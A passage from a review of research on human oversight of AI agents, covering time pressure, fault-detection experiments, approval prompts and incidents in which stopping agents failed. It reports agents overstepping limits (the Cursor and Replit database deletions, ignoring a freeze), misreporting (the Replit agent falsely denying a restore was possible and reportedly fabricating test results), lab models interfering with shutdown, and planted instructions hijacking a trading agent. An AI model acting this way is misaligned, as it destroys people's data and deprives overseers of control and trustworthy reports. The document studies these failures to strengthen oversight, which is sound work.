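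Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found a similar advantage in a different task. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage and had either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each. The shorter limit made decisions worse for people with no aid and for people who saw the aid's advice before inspecting the image themselves, but not for people who saw the advice afterwards. With either order, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

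Explaining an automated system's advice better doesn't seem to remove the effects of time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject an automated system's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. People made more accurate decisions when they had more information about the system's reasoning, but even then they did worse with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. An explanation takes time to read, so an overseer with only a few seconds may get little from it.

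### When haste improves the score

Time pressure can improve results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research by Rice and Keller (2009), in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Those under time pressure tended to follow it and did at least as well as the aid alone. In the luggage experiments, however, time pressure never improved overall performance.

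A simple formula shows how haste can help in one setting and hurt in another. Let $r$ be the share of cases in which the automation is right, $a$ the probability that the overseer accepts correct advice, and $c$ the probability that the overseer catches and corrects wrong advice. The share of correct final decisions is then

$$r\,a + (1-r)\,c$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that haste raises the share of correct outputs the overseer accepts ($a$) from 80% to 90% but cuts the share of errors they catch ($c$) from 60% to 30%. If the automation is right 95% of the time, the share of correct decisions rises from 79% to 87%. If it is right only 60% of the time, the share falls from 72% to 66%. In both cases the overseer catches half as many errors.

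The first case probably better describes most AI agents in everyday use, and it is the more misleading one. A company could shorten the time for approvals, see overall results improve, and not realise that its overseers now miss most of the agent's mistakes. If those mistakes are rare but serious, $c$ matters more than the overall score, and a trial should measure $c$ separately.

Testing whether people catch an automated system's errors takes many cases when the system is rarely wrong. If a face-matching system is right 92.3% of the time, each participant would have to judge 260 pairs of faces to see 20 wrong answers. Raising the error rate would shorten the trial, but it would also teach participants to distrust the system.

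Another option is to measure how much people check, which produces data even when the advice is right. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) hid the X-ray images so that participants had to uncover them with the mouse. This recorded how much of each image a person had looked at before deciding. An oversight interface could record whether someone opened the list of files before approving their deletion.

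People can also make poor judgements when they have plenty of time. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. When an AI system's predictions were most misleading, participants were 96% to 120% worse at telling emergencies from other cases than they were without AI. A drop of more than 100% means they were, on average, more worried about the non-emergencies than the emergencies. The experiment didn't test a deadline, so removing the time limit from an approval request wouldn't by itself protect an overseer from convincing but wrong advice.

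### How quickly people take over a car

Automated cars offer a lot of data on how long people need to respond to a clear request. According to the systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), an analysis of 520 cases from published research found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another set of 1,143 cases, from four vehicle manufacturers, averaged 1.14 seconds. Many of these cases presumably involved test drivers who were already watching the road.

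The review found no agreement on a single takeover time for every situation. Results depend on the driver's age, what the driver was doing, how urgent the situation was, how much traffic there was, and whether the takeover request was a sound, a light or a vibration. They also depend on what counts as taking over, since a driver who touches the wheel after two seconds may not yet know what is on the road ahead.

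A simulator experiment with 60 people aged 20 to 76 timed each stage of taking back control separately. After a drive with a very distracting task, it took 3 to 4 seconds for 90% of the drivers to look at the road, 6 to 7 seconds to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and 7 to 8 seconds to switch off the automation. These figures are more useful than an average for setting a time limit because they show how long nearly everyone needs. But drivers can switch off the automation before they understand the situation, which may partly explain the 27 seconds that Saghafian and colleagues cite for recovering from another task.

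An overseer of an AI agent faces the same stages but may need much longer. A driver looks up and sees a familiar road, while someone who opens a laptop after an alert might see hundreds of lines of commands. Neither 2.72 seconds nor any other figure from driving is a sound estimate of the time an overseer needs.

### The four-second assumption in the Boeing 737 MAX

The certified design of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. Its MCAS software could push the nose down automatically, and faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. The pilots couldn't regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

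In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract a mistaken activation of MCAS. US guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond within 4 seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic.

In 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the nose-down movement without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the same failure also set off a vibrating control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out which of several alarms pointed to the real problem, and they didn't respond as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure could produce when they estimate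 how pilots will respond.

The research on drivers shows that a response time of 4 seconds is plausible for a single, obvious fault. The mistake was to apply it to a confusing failure. A trial with an AI agent could repeat this mistake by planting one clear error in an otherwise quiet session. If a real failure would also fill the screen with error messages and bring calls from colleagues, the trial has to include those too.

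### An alert that encouraged people to wait

An alert can also change whether people intervene at all. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested this at Coventry University with 24 people who supervised simulated fleets of automated vehicles. Each person supervised 3, 5, 7 and 9 vehicles in separate 15-minute sessions, using a screen that showed the view from every vehicle. They had to spot any stuck vehicle and hand it over to a colleague who could help.

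The vehicles often stopped for ordinary reasons, such as traffic lights or passengers getting out. A timer showed how long each had been stopped, and a short text message gave the reason. After 10 seconds, the border around the video turned amber. Bogg and Birrell expected this alert to help people notice vehicles in trouble, so in each session they removed it from one vehicle's final stop to see whether people would miss more problems.

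People intervened more often when the alert was missing, both for vehicles that needed help and for those that didn't. The alert therefore reduced useful interventions as well as needless ones. The effect sizes were about 0.58 and 0.65, which are large by the usual convention.

The instructions may explain why, because participants had learned that amber meant the vehicle had stopped but was expected to move again soon. The designers wanted the colour to attract attention, but it also gave participants a reason to wait. When the border did not change, they may have suspected a fault in the vehicle. The alert was always missing at a vehicle's last stop in a session, so tiredness or learning could also account for some of the difference.

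Long stops made people uneasy even when nothing was wrong. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (correlation 0.83). More than half of all needless interventions involved passengers getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants suggested that a camera inside the vehicle or an update about the passengers would have reassured them.

The text messages had the strongest influence on whether people intervened. People intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. This works well as long as vehicles detect their own problems. People might not help a stuck vehicle that reports no problem, or stop an AI agent that reports steady progress while it deletes the wrong files.

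Bogg and Birrell recommend a message that confirms when everything is going as expected, and no message when the vehicle's confidence is low. In their experiment, the missing message prompted people to act. But relying on a missing message is risky, because an overseer who isn't looking at the screen may not notice it, and it can also mean that the network connection has dropped. A safer design might show uncertainty with a separate signal.

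### Several difficulties at once

Few experiments combine these conditions the way real emergencies do. Tomzig and colleagues combined a short night, a sudden awakening and a 30-second limit, and Wiedemann and colleagues combined alcohol with distraction. Neither experiment varied all of its conditions separately, so we can't tell whether their combined effect is worse than their separate effects added together. None of the experiments described here on automated advice or takeovers tested people in the cold or wearing gloves.

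The combination of sleep loss and time pressure is especially important. The tired students in the life-support experiment avoided the aid's mistake by checking more, which took them about 3 seconds longer, and they had enough time to do it. A deadline could remove that protection, because with a limit of 20 seconds many of them would have had to check less or act too late. Researchers could observe the effects of haste in the deadline experiments, but they hadn't kept those participants awake all night.

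Testing every combination of $k$ conditions, each either present or absent, requires $2^k$ groups. Sleep loss, alcohol, cold, gloves and a short time limit would require 32 groups, or 480 people with 15 in each. It is more practical to test only combinations that an overseer is likely to face. For example, an on-call engineer might be woken by an alert with only a few minutes to act, and a warehouse supervisor might be wearing gloves in a cold building with other work to do.

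## How well do people oversee AI agents in experiments?

AI agents do more varied work than the automation in cars, power plants and luggage scanners, which has a fairly narrow job. The same agent may write a program and compare ticket prices, and its output usually looks finished. Researchers have recently begun to test how well people catch agents' mistakes. Participants have done poorly, even though they were not sleep-deprived or limited to a few seconds.

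### Faults that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people built small Python functions with a coding agent. After two practice problems, each person did six tasks in two rounds of three. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. They could move on only once the code passed an automatic check, which the instructions warned covered only basic functions.

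In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task and faulty code for the other two. One fault was visible, because it made the check fail and a comment explained the problem. The other was silent, because the code broke one of the requirements but still passed the check. In a billing task, for example, the program should have subtracted refunds from a member's charges, but the faulty version ignored them. Anyone who tried a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

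Participants fixed the silent fault in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed all participants how their first three solutions had done, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. The first-round rate is probably closer to ordinary use, because employees who use an agent at work don't usually get that warning.

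The results depended even more on the fault than on the round. Nine of the 12 people given the silent fault in the billing task fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a fault in a timetable task, where the code merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". A trial with only one of these faults would have made oversight look either fairly good or almost hopeless.

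Skill seemed to help, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent faults, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who delegate work to agents every day may be no better at checking it.

The experiment can't provide a comparable success rate for visible faults, because participants couldn't continue until the check passed. The failed check alerted them to the fault, and the comment explained much of the problem. With a silent fault, they had to notice and understand the problem themselves.

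### Where the missed faults slipped through

Most participants who missed a silent fault had made some effort to check the code. In 65 of the 71 silent-fault tasks, people did something beyond the required check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own work. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got, and their counts show where the 43 misses happened:

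| How far the participant got | Missed faults |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |

In the nine cases in the last two rows, people had the evidence in front of them and still handed over faulty code. An alert to check more would have helped them little. It might not have helped the 23 people who made general checks either, since they were already checking and needed to know what to look for.

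This limits what researchers can learn from a trial's activity logs. A record of whether someone opened a file or ran a test would reveal the six cases with no extra checking, but the 23 cases of general checking would look like proper oversight. People who caught the fault spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who missed it), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The researchers recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart activity with a watch, but neither reliably distinguished catches from misses.

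### Feeling careful and catching faults

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their program met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they missed the silent fault. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for people who had fixed the fault and 4.12 for those who hadn't. After participants saw their first-round results, average confidence on silent-fault tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09, a difference that could easily be chance.

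A second question, about how thoroughly participants had checked the agent's work, was more informative. Their ratings averaged 4.14 for faults they caught and 3.49 for faults they missed. Sixteen participants caught one silent fault and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they caught.

The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person at different times. People who generally gave high ratings didn't spend more time checking or run more tests than people who gave low ones, so an employer couldn't use the ratings to choose the best overseer. But if someone's rating was below their usual level, that might be a reason to have a colleague look at the work.

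Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they caught the fault, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairs. Even so, a six-minute limit would presumably have stopped many of the successful participants before they finished, while hardly affecting many of those who noticed nothing.

### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its work without checking it much. One recalled that finding a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers therefore looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards.

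When the silent fault came in the next task, participants fixed it 12 times out of 24 (50%). When a task the agent did correctly came in between, they fixed it 1 time out of 11 (9%). A single success by the agent may have made people relax again.

The evidence for this is thin. The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six. If the order made no difference, a gap this wide would still occur about 5% of the time, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. The paper also gives an overall success rate of 40% (14 of 35) after a visible failure, but the successes in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate would double to 18%.

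Overall, people did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% compared with 39%). Any benefit is brief, but a trial that plants a fault every few minutes could still keep its participants unusually alert.

### Judging an answer from the agent's record

People often leave an agent to work and come back when it has finished, then have to decide from the record of what it did whether to accept its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, its steps and screenshots.

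In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

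The second study tested three ways to summarise the record: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a short text that linked each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They used each design on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

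People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with highlighted text and screenshots and compared it with Magentic-UI's original display. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7:

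| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence overall | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small rise in accuracy came from fewer false interventions: participants rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one. The new display also made people faster at recognising errors and more confident when they missed them, but the paper's averages imply that they missed just as many, accepting 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display.

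One likely reason is that the researchers wrote the checklists from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside it. Twelve people are too few to measure the effect on confidence precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no increase to a very large one.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

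Websites can also mislead an agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 shopping, social media and video pages, each with one manipulative feature, such as a pre-ticked consent box. They didn't tell their 22 participants what the study was about. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching a recording. Participants let the video play to show approval and skipped the task to show disagreement.

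In Tang and colleagues' data, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising the agent than when working without it in 10 of the 16 tasks, and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it either way. Tang and colleagues nonetheless write that supervision helped in 14 tasks. The largest improvement was with preselected settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Avoidance fell from 40% to 25% with pages that misleadingly implied that users had to register. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so one or two of them could account for the smaller differences.

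The agent itself probably accounts for some of this success. In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself and paused to ask the user about the other five. With supervisors, avoidance was at least 91% for each of those 11, and a person could probably have done well on them by letting the video run. For the five that required a human decision, avoidance ranged from 25% to 82%. The average for those five was 54%, still above the 33% for people working alone, perhaps because the agent's question drew attention to the problem.

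The experiment couldn't measure how often people intervene when there is no manipulation, because every page contained one. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided the manipulation without recognising it. The researchers could have distinguished caution from good judgement by including a few pages without manipulation.

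Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had chosen and overlooked manipulative claims about the others. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. The display showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight people said they switched between the panels and often missed what the agent did. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

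Narrow attention is especially risky when the agent's mistake is an omission. A person who follows each click may see the agent buy a ticket correctly and never learn that a cheaper one was listed on the next tab.

### When people interrupt an agent

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when people choose to step in, without planting any faults. Twenty participants each did ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing, for a total of 400 runs. Participants used a browser extension that highlights the agent's next action and lets the user pause the agent, take over and hand back control. On the set tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the person took 1.6.

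Participants stepped in when the agent made a mistake, kept repeating itself or couldn't handle a complicated menu, and to prevent errors they might not be able to undo. Sometimes they stepped in when the agent had done nothing wrong. For example, someone who asked it to buy toothpaste might realise they wanted a different brand only after seeing its choice. Researchers would misclassify such cases if they counted every interruption as a caught fault, or every interruption without a fault as the participant's mistake.

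People also had different habits. Huq and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

- Hands-off users rarely or never intervened.
- Takeover users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves.
- Hands-on users intervened often and passed control back and forth.
- Collaborative users made short, early corrections and then let the agent continue.

Without planted faults, we cannot tell which habit is safest. The hands-off users may have been inattentive, or they may have watched closely and found nothing worth changing.

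The researchers also trained AI models to predict when a person would intervene, so that an agent could ask for help at the right moment. Their best model predicted correctly at 85.3% of steps. A model that always predicted no intervention would have scored the same, because people intervened at only 14.7% of steps. The trained model correctly predicted about 22% of the interventions. In a follow-up with 16 people, participants rated an agent that used such predictions as more useful than the original, but those ratings don't show whether they caught more mistakes with it.

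To interrupt an agent, people also need to know what it is doing. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes participants who watched an agent attentively but still lost track of whether it was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them. Someone in that position could think a stop command had worked when it hadn't.

### Approving one action at a time

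Many agents ask permission before they do anything important. This gives the overseer a clear moment to decide, but the request may leave out information they need. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the overseer can see the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

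Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They divided the volunteers among four versions of the approval prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
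| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Giving them more information produced most of the improvement, reducing unsafe approvals to 39 out of 120. Organising that information around the request's consequence reduced them to 29, almost a quarter, though this further drop could be chance. People took twice as long to answer this last prompt as the ordinary one.

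Another way to reduce the burden is to let people set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

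The group with rules had the weakest protection, and the share of unwanted actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action individually. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, participants approved 133 when asked. Based on these figures, about 60% of unwanted actions went through in this group, compared with about 40% in the group that approved each action.

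These sessions were short, and months of approvals may make people less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), an analysis of how people review code written by AI agents, found that reviewers approved more of it over time and commented 28% less. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that some of them were checking less, though they may also have had good reason to trust the agents more.

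### What the experiments have not tested

The four studies of checking, supervising and interrupting agents differ in how much they told participants and in how closely their tasks resemble real oversight:

| Study | Participants | What they knew about faults | Deadline | Impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python users aged 19 to 35 | The check was incomplete; results shown after the first round | None reported | None imposed |
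| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology employees | They had to judge whether each answer was right | 5 minutes, not enforced | None imposed |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 adults, average age 31 | Not told about the manipulation | None reported | None imposed |
| Huq and colleagues | 20 people aged 20 to 30 who knew AI agents | No planted faults | None reported | None imposed |

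Most of these people were young, and many already used AI agents. They may represent office workers at a software company reasonably well, but nurses or warehouse supervisors less well. People also missed errors when they were told to look for them. The technology employees knew that their only task was to judge the answers, and they still accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

The studies also leave out much of what happens after someone decides to intervene. The coding agent had already written its faulty code, Magentic-UI had finished its work in the third study, and the Operator study used a recording. Only Huq and colleagues let people interrupt an agent throughout its work, but they planted no faults for people to catch in time. These experiments therefore mainly test noticing, understanding and deciding, and none measures all five steps against a time budget.

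A limited search in December 2026 found no study from that year that deliberately impaired people overseeing AI agents or set a deadline after which an intervention came too late. The closest to a deadline was a timer used by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which turned red after five minutes. The researcher gently reminded anyone who hadn't noticed, but late answers still counted. The timer was meant to fit all the tasks into an hour. Every participant had it with both displays, so the study can't show how the time limit affected their judgement.

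*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. This is plausible, but the interviews didn't test it.

The closest experiment on fatigue, by Guangrui Fan and three co-authors, used coding assistants rather than agents. *When Help Hurts*, the CHI 2026 map's review of their paper, reports that 60 people did three Python tasks under different conditions, with and without AI help. Stress and fatigue increased over the tasks, partly because people had to check the AI's code. Checking can therefore tire an overseer, but the researchers measured fatigue as a result of the work and didn't set out to compare tired overseers with rested ones. The life-support experiment did compare them, but an alarm signalled when its students should look.

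## Why do attempts to stop AI agents fail in practice?

Most experiments on AI oversight end before anyone has to stop a running agent, so the evidence on failed stops comes largely from reports of real incidents. The reports are incomplete, but many of the failures had little to do with how alert the overseer was. Sometimes the damage was done before anyone could react, and in other cases all or part of the system kept running after someone ordered it to stop.

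### What went wrong in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 records from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They searched for the names of known agent products, incidents tagged "agentic" and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They checked the news reports behind 950 candidates and kept 695 in which a system already in use failed while interacting with people. To see what the search had missed, they read 280 of the remaining records and found 23 more that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of the relevant ones.

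The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They also separated systems that involved a person at every step (low autonomy, 453 incidents) from those that acted on their own between check-ins (high autonomy, 242 incidents). Four of the 12 kinds concern what happens after an error:

| What went wrong | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
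|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The problem was visible, but nobody had a chance to intervene in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand control to a person, but it didn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected couldn't undo or properly repair the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Lack of time played a part in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and only 1% of the others. This is plausible because an autonomous agent can finish a series of actions before anyone looks. But Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the incidents people reported, not how common each failure is, and they draw no conclusions from differences in the counts. The news covers cases where an agent deletes a database but usually not those where an employee stops it in time. The high-autonomy incidents are also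 mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

Many of the 42 failed interventions have little to do with stop buttons. Most of the 25 low-autonomy cases involved systems that continued after a user objected, such as the companion chatbot Replika, which kept making sexual advances to users who had rejected them. Only 17 cases, including the emptied mailbox, involved systems acting largely on their own.

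### A database deleted in nine seconds

The best-known case with no time to intervene happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April 2026. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. A coding agent called Cursor was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion also removed its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, with no prompt for a person to confirm it.

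None of the five steps could realistically have happened in time. Even someone watching the agent's commands would have had only seconds to notice the deletion, realise that it affected live data, decide to interrupt the job and send a stop command. Railway's system carried out the deletion as soon as it received the request, so halting the agent a second later might not have stopped the deletion.

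A faster stop button would therefore have made little difference. Crane called for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email. While the agent waited for an answer, the overseer would have had time to notice, understand and decide. But the wording of the request would have mattered. When asked afterwards, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, although an AI model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. If the request had described the volume as test data, a busy person could easily have approved it. People in Hossain and colleagues' experiment often approved unsafe requests when they saw only a short description.

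Railway chose to delay deletions instead. Its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request from a program deleted the volume immediately. Railway now allows 48 hours in both cases, so people have days rather than seconds to intervene. The delay works best for data whose loss people notice quickly, such as a rental company's reservations. The loss of an old archive might go unnoticed for longer than 48 hours.

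A better interface could also have shortened the recovery. Railway had further backups elsewhere, but after the deletion its screens made them look unavailable. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, yet Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he contacted Crane. A notice that the data was recoverable, with details of whom to call, might have saved PocketOS most of a day.

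### A freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a professional network. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. The deletion included data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, Dhaka Stream reports. Lemkin found out only after it was complete.

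Lemkin had decided and acted before anything went wrong, which ought to be the easiest kind of intervention. The fifth step failed because his freeze was only an instruction to the agent and never took effect. Wang and colleagues describe a typed prohibition as a request that the agent weighs against others, not a boundary it cannot cross. Lemkin thought he had forbidden changes, so he had little reason to watch for them. Yue's instruction to wait had the same weakness, and the software also lost it.

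A better interface could have helped here, but only if it controlled what the agent was able to do. A freeze switch that removes the agent's permission to change live data works whatever the agent does next. A switch that only adds a sentence to the agent's instructions could look identical on screen, and might make people more confident in a freeze that doesn't work. People would see the difference only when the agent tried to change live data, so any trial of a freeze should include such an attempt.

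Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating test and live databases, improved its system for restoring earlier versions and started developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases protects live data even if the agent ignores an instruction and the overseer doesn't notice.

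The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work. He recovered the data himself, and Masad later said that a one-click restore was available. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still get back. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page says that the agent also reportedly fabricated test results. Overseers need a way to check what has happened, and what they can still reverse, without asking the agent that caused the damage.

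### What keeps running after a stop

Even when an agent stops, other systems may continue the work it started. An agent acts by sending requests to services such as banks, email systems and warehouses, which carry them out on their own schedule. In an example from Gulf News, halting an agent that has already sent a payment instruction may not cancel the payment, and someone has to find out whether it is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Meanwhile, the agent's dashboard shows no new activity, so an overseer could easily conclude that the danger has passed.

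Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to deal with each of them. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, an attacker planted instructions for an automated trading agent to move funds, and nobody saw them in the queue until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. A display that lists only an agent's current activity would not have shown those instructions.

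People and equipment are even harder to call back. An Australian telecommunications company had a bot for managing network faults that repeatedly sent technicians out by mistake, and it continued while staff were trying to stop it. Stopping the bot didn't bring back the technicians it had already sent. In a case like this, the harm grows until the order to stop takes effect.

Attempts to stop agents can also fail when software runs several tasks at once. Khan (2026) reports in *Stop Means Stop* that none of six widely used open-source agent frameworks reliably blocked every action that their pause, cancel and time-limit controls were supposed to prevent.

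The more agents there are, the harder it is to stop all of them. Suppose that a stop order works on each of $k$ agents with probability $q$, and that one agent's response doesn't affect another's. The probability that all of them stop is

$$q^k$$

If each agent stopped 95% of the time (an invented figure) and failures were independent, a team of ten would stop completely only about 60% of the time. Real failures may be linked, because a single fault in the control system could affect the whole team. The fifth step also lasts until the slowest agent stops. If nine agents halt in 2 seconds and the tenth takes a minute, $t_{\text{effect}}$ is a minute.

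In interim advice on 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that this may require cutting off the agent's access to the network and to the computers that run the AI model. Without the model, the agent can't choose new actions, and without the network, it can't send them anywhere, but neither measure recalls a payment that has already been sent.

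Stopping an AI agent abruptly can also cause harm. Perez compares AI agents with chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can release heat or pressure that the running process was controlling, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. An agent halted halfway through moving customer records might leave some records in two places and others in neither. The fastest way to stop an agent may not leave the system in a safe state, and staff need to check unfinished work before they restart the agent.

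### When nobody stops the system

Perez, a law professor, also studied how often anything interrupts a harmful AI system. He used about 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, which range from fake videos to driverless cars. Two language models from different companies independently classified each incident, and Perez settled their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed in advance. He removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

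In 972 of these incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from real-time technical controls. The others came from regulators, courts, companies withdrawing their products, or providers cutting off a service.

Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, someone had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but a legal power or duty (506 cases) or a technology (126 cases) was missing. For highly autonomous systems, however, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Only 6 of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots.

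The database collects incidents in which something went wrong, so it would seldom include a quick intervention that prevented harm. The 80% figure is therefore not the failure rate of attempts to stop AI. The classifications are also uncertain. The two language models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents before Perez resolved their disagreements, and he considers the autonomy ratings the least reliable.

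Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. Far more often, the system had no stop mechanism, or had one that nobody used. However, AI models have interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests. Most of the incidents in his collection are from before 2026, and more capable agents could resist more often.

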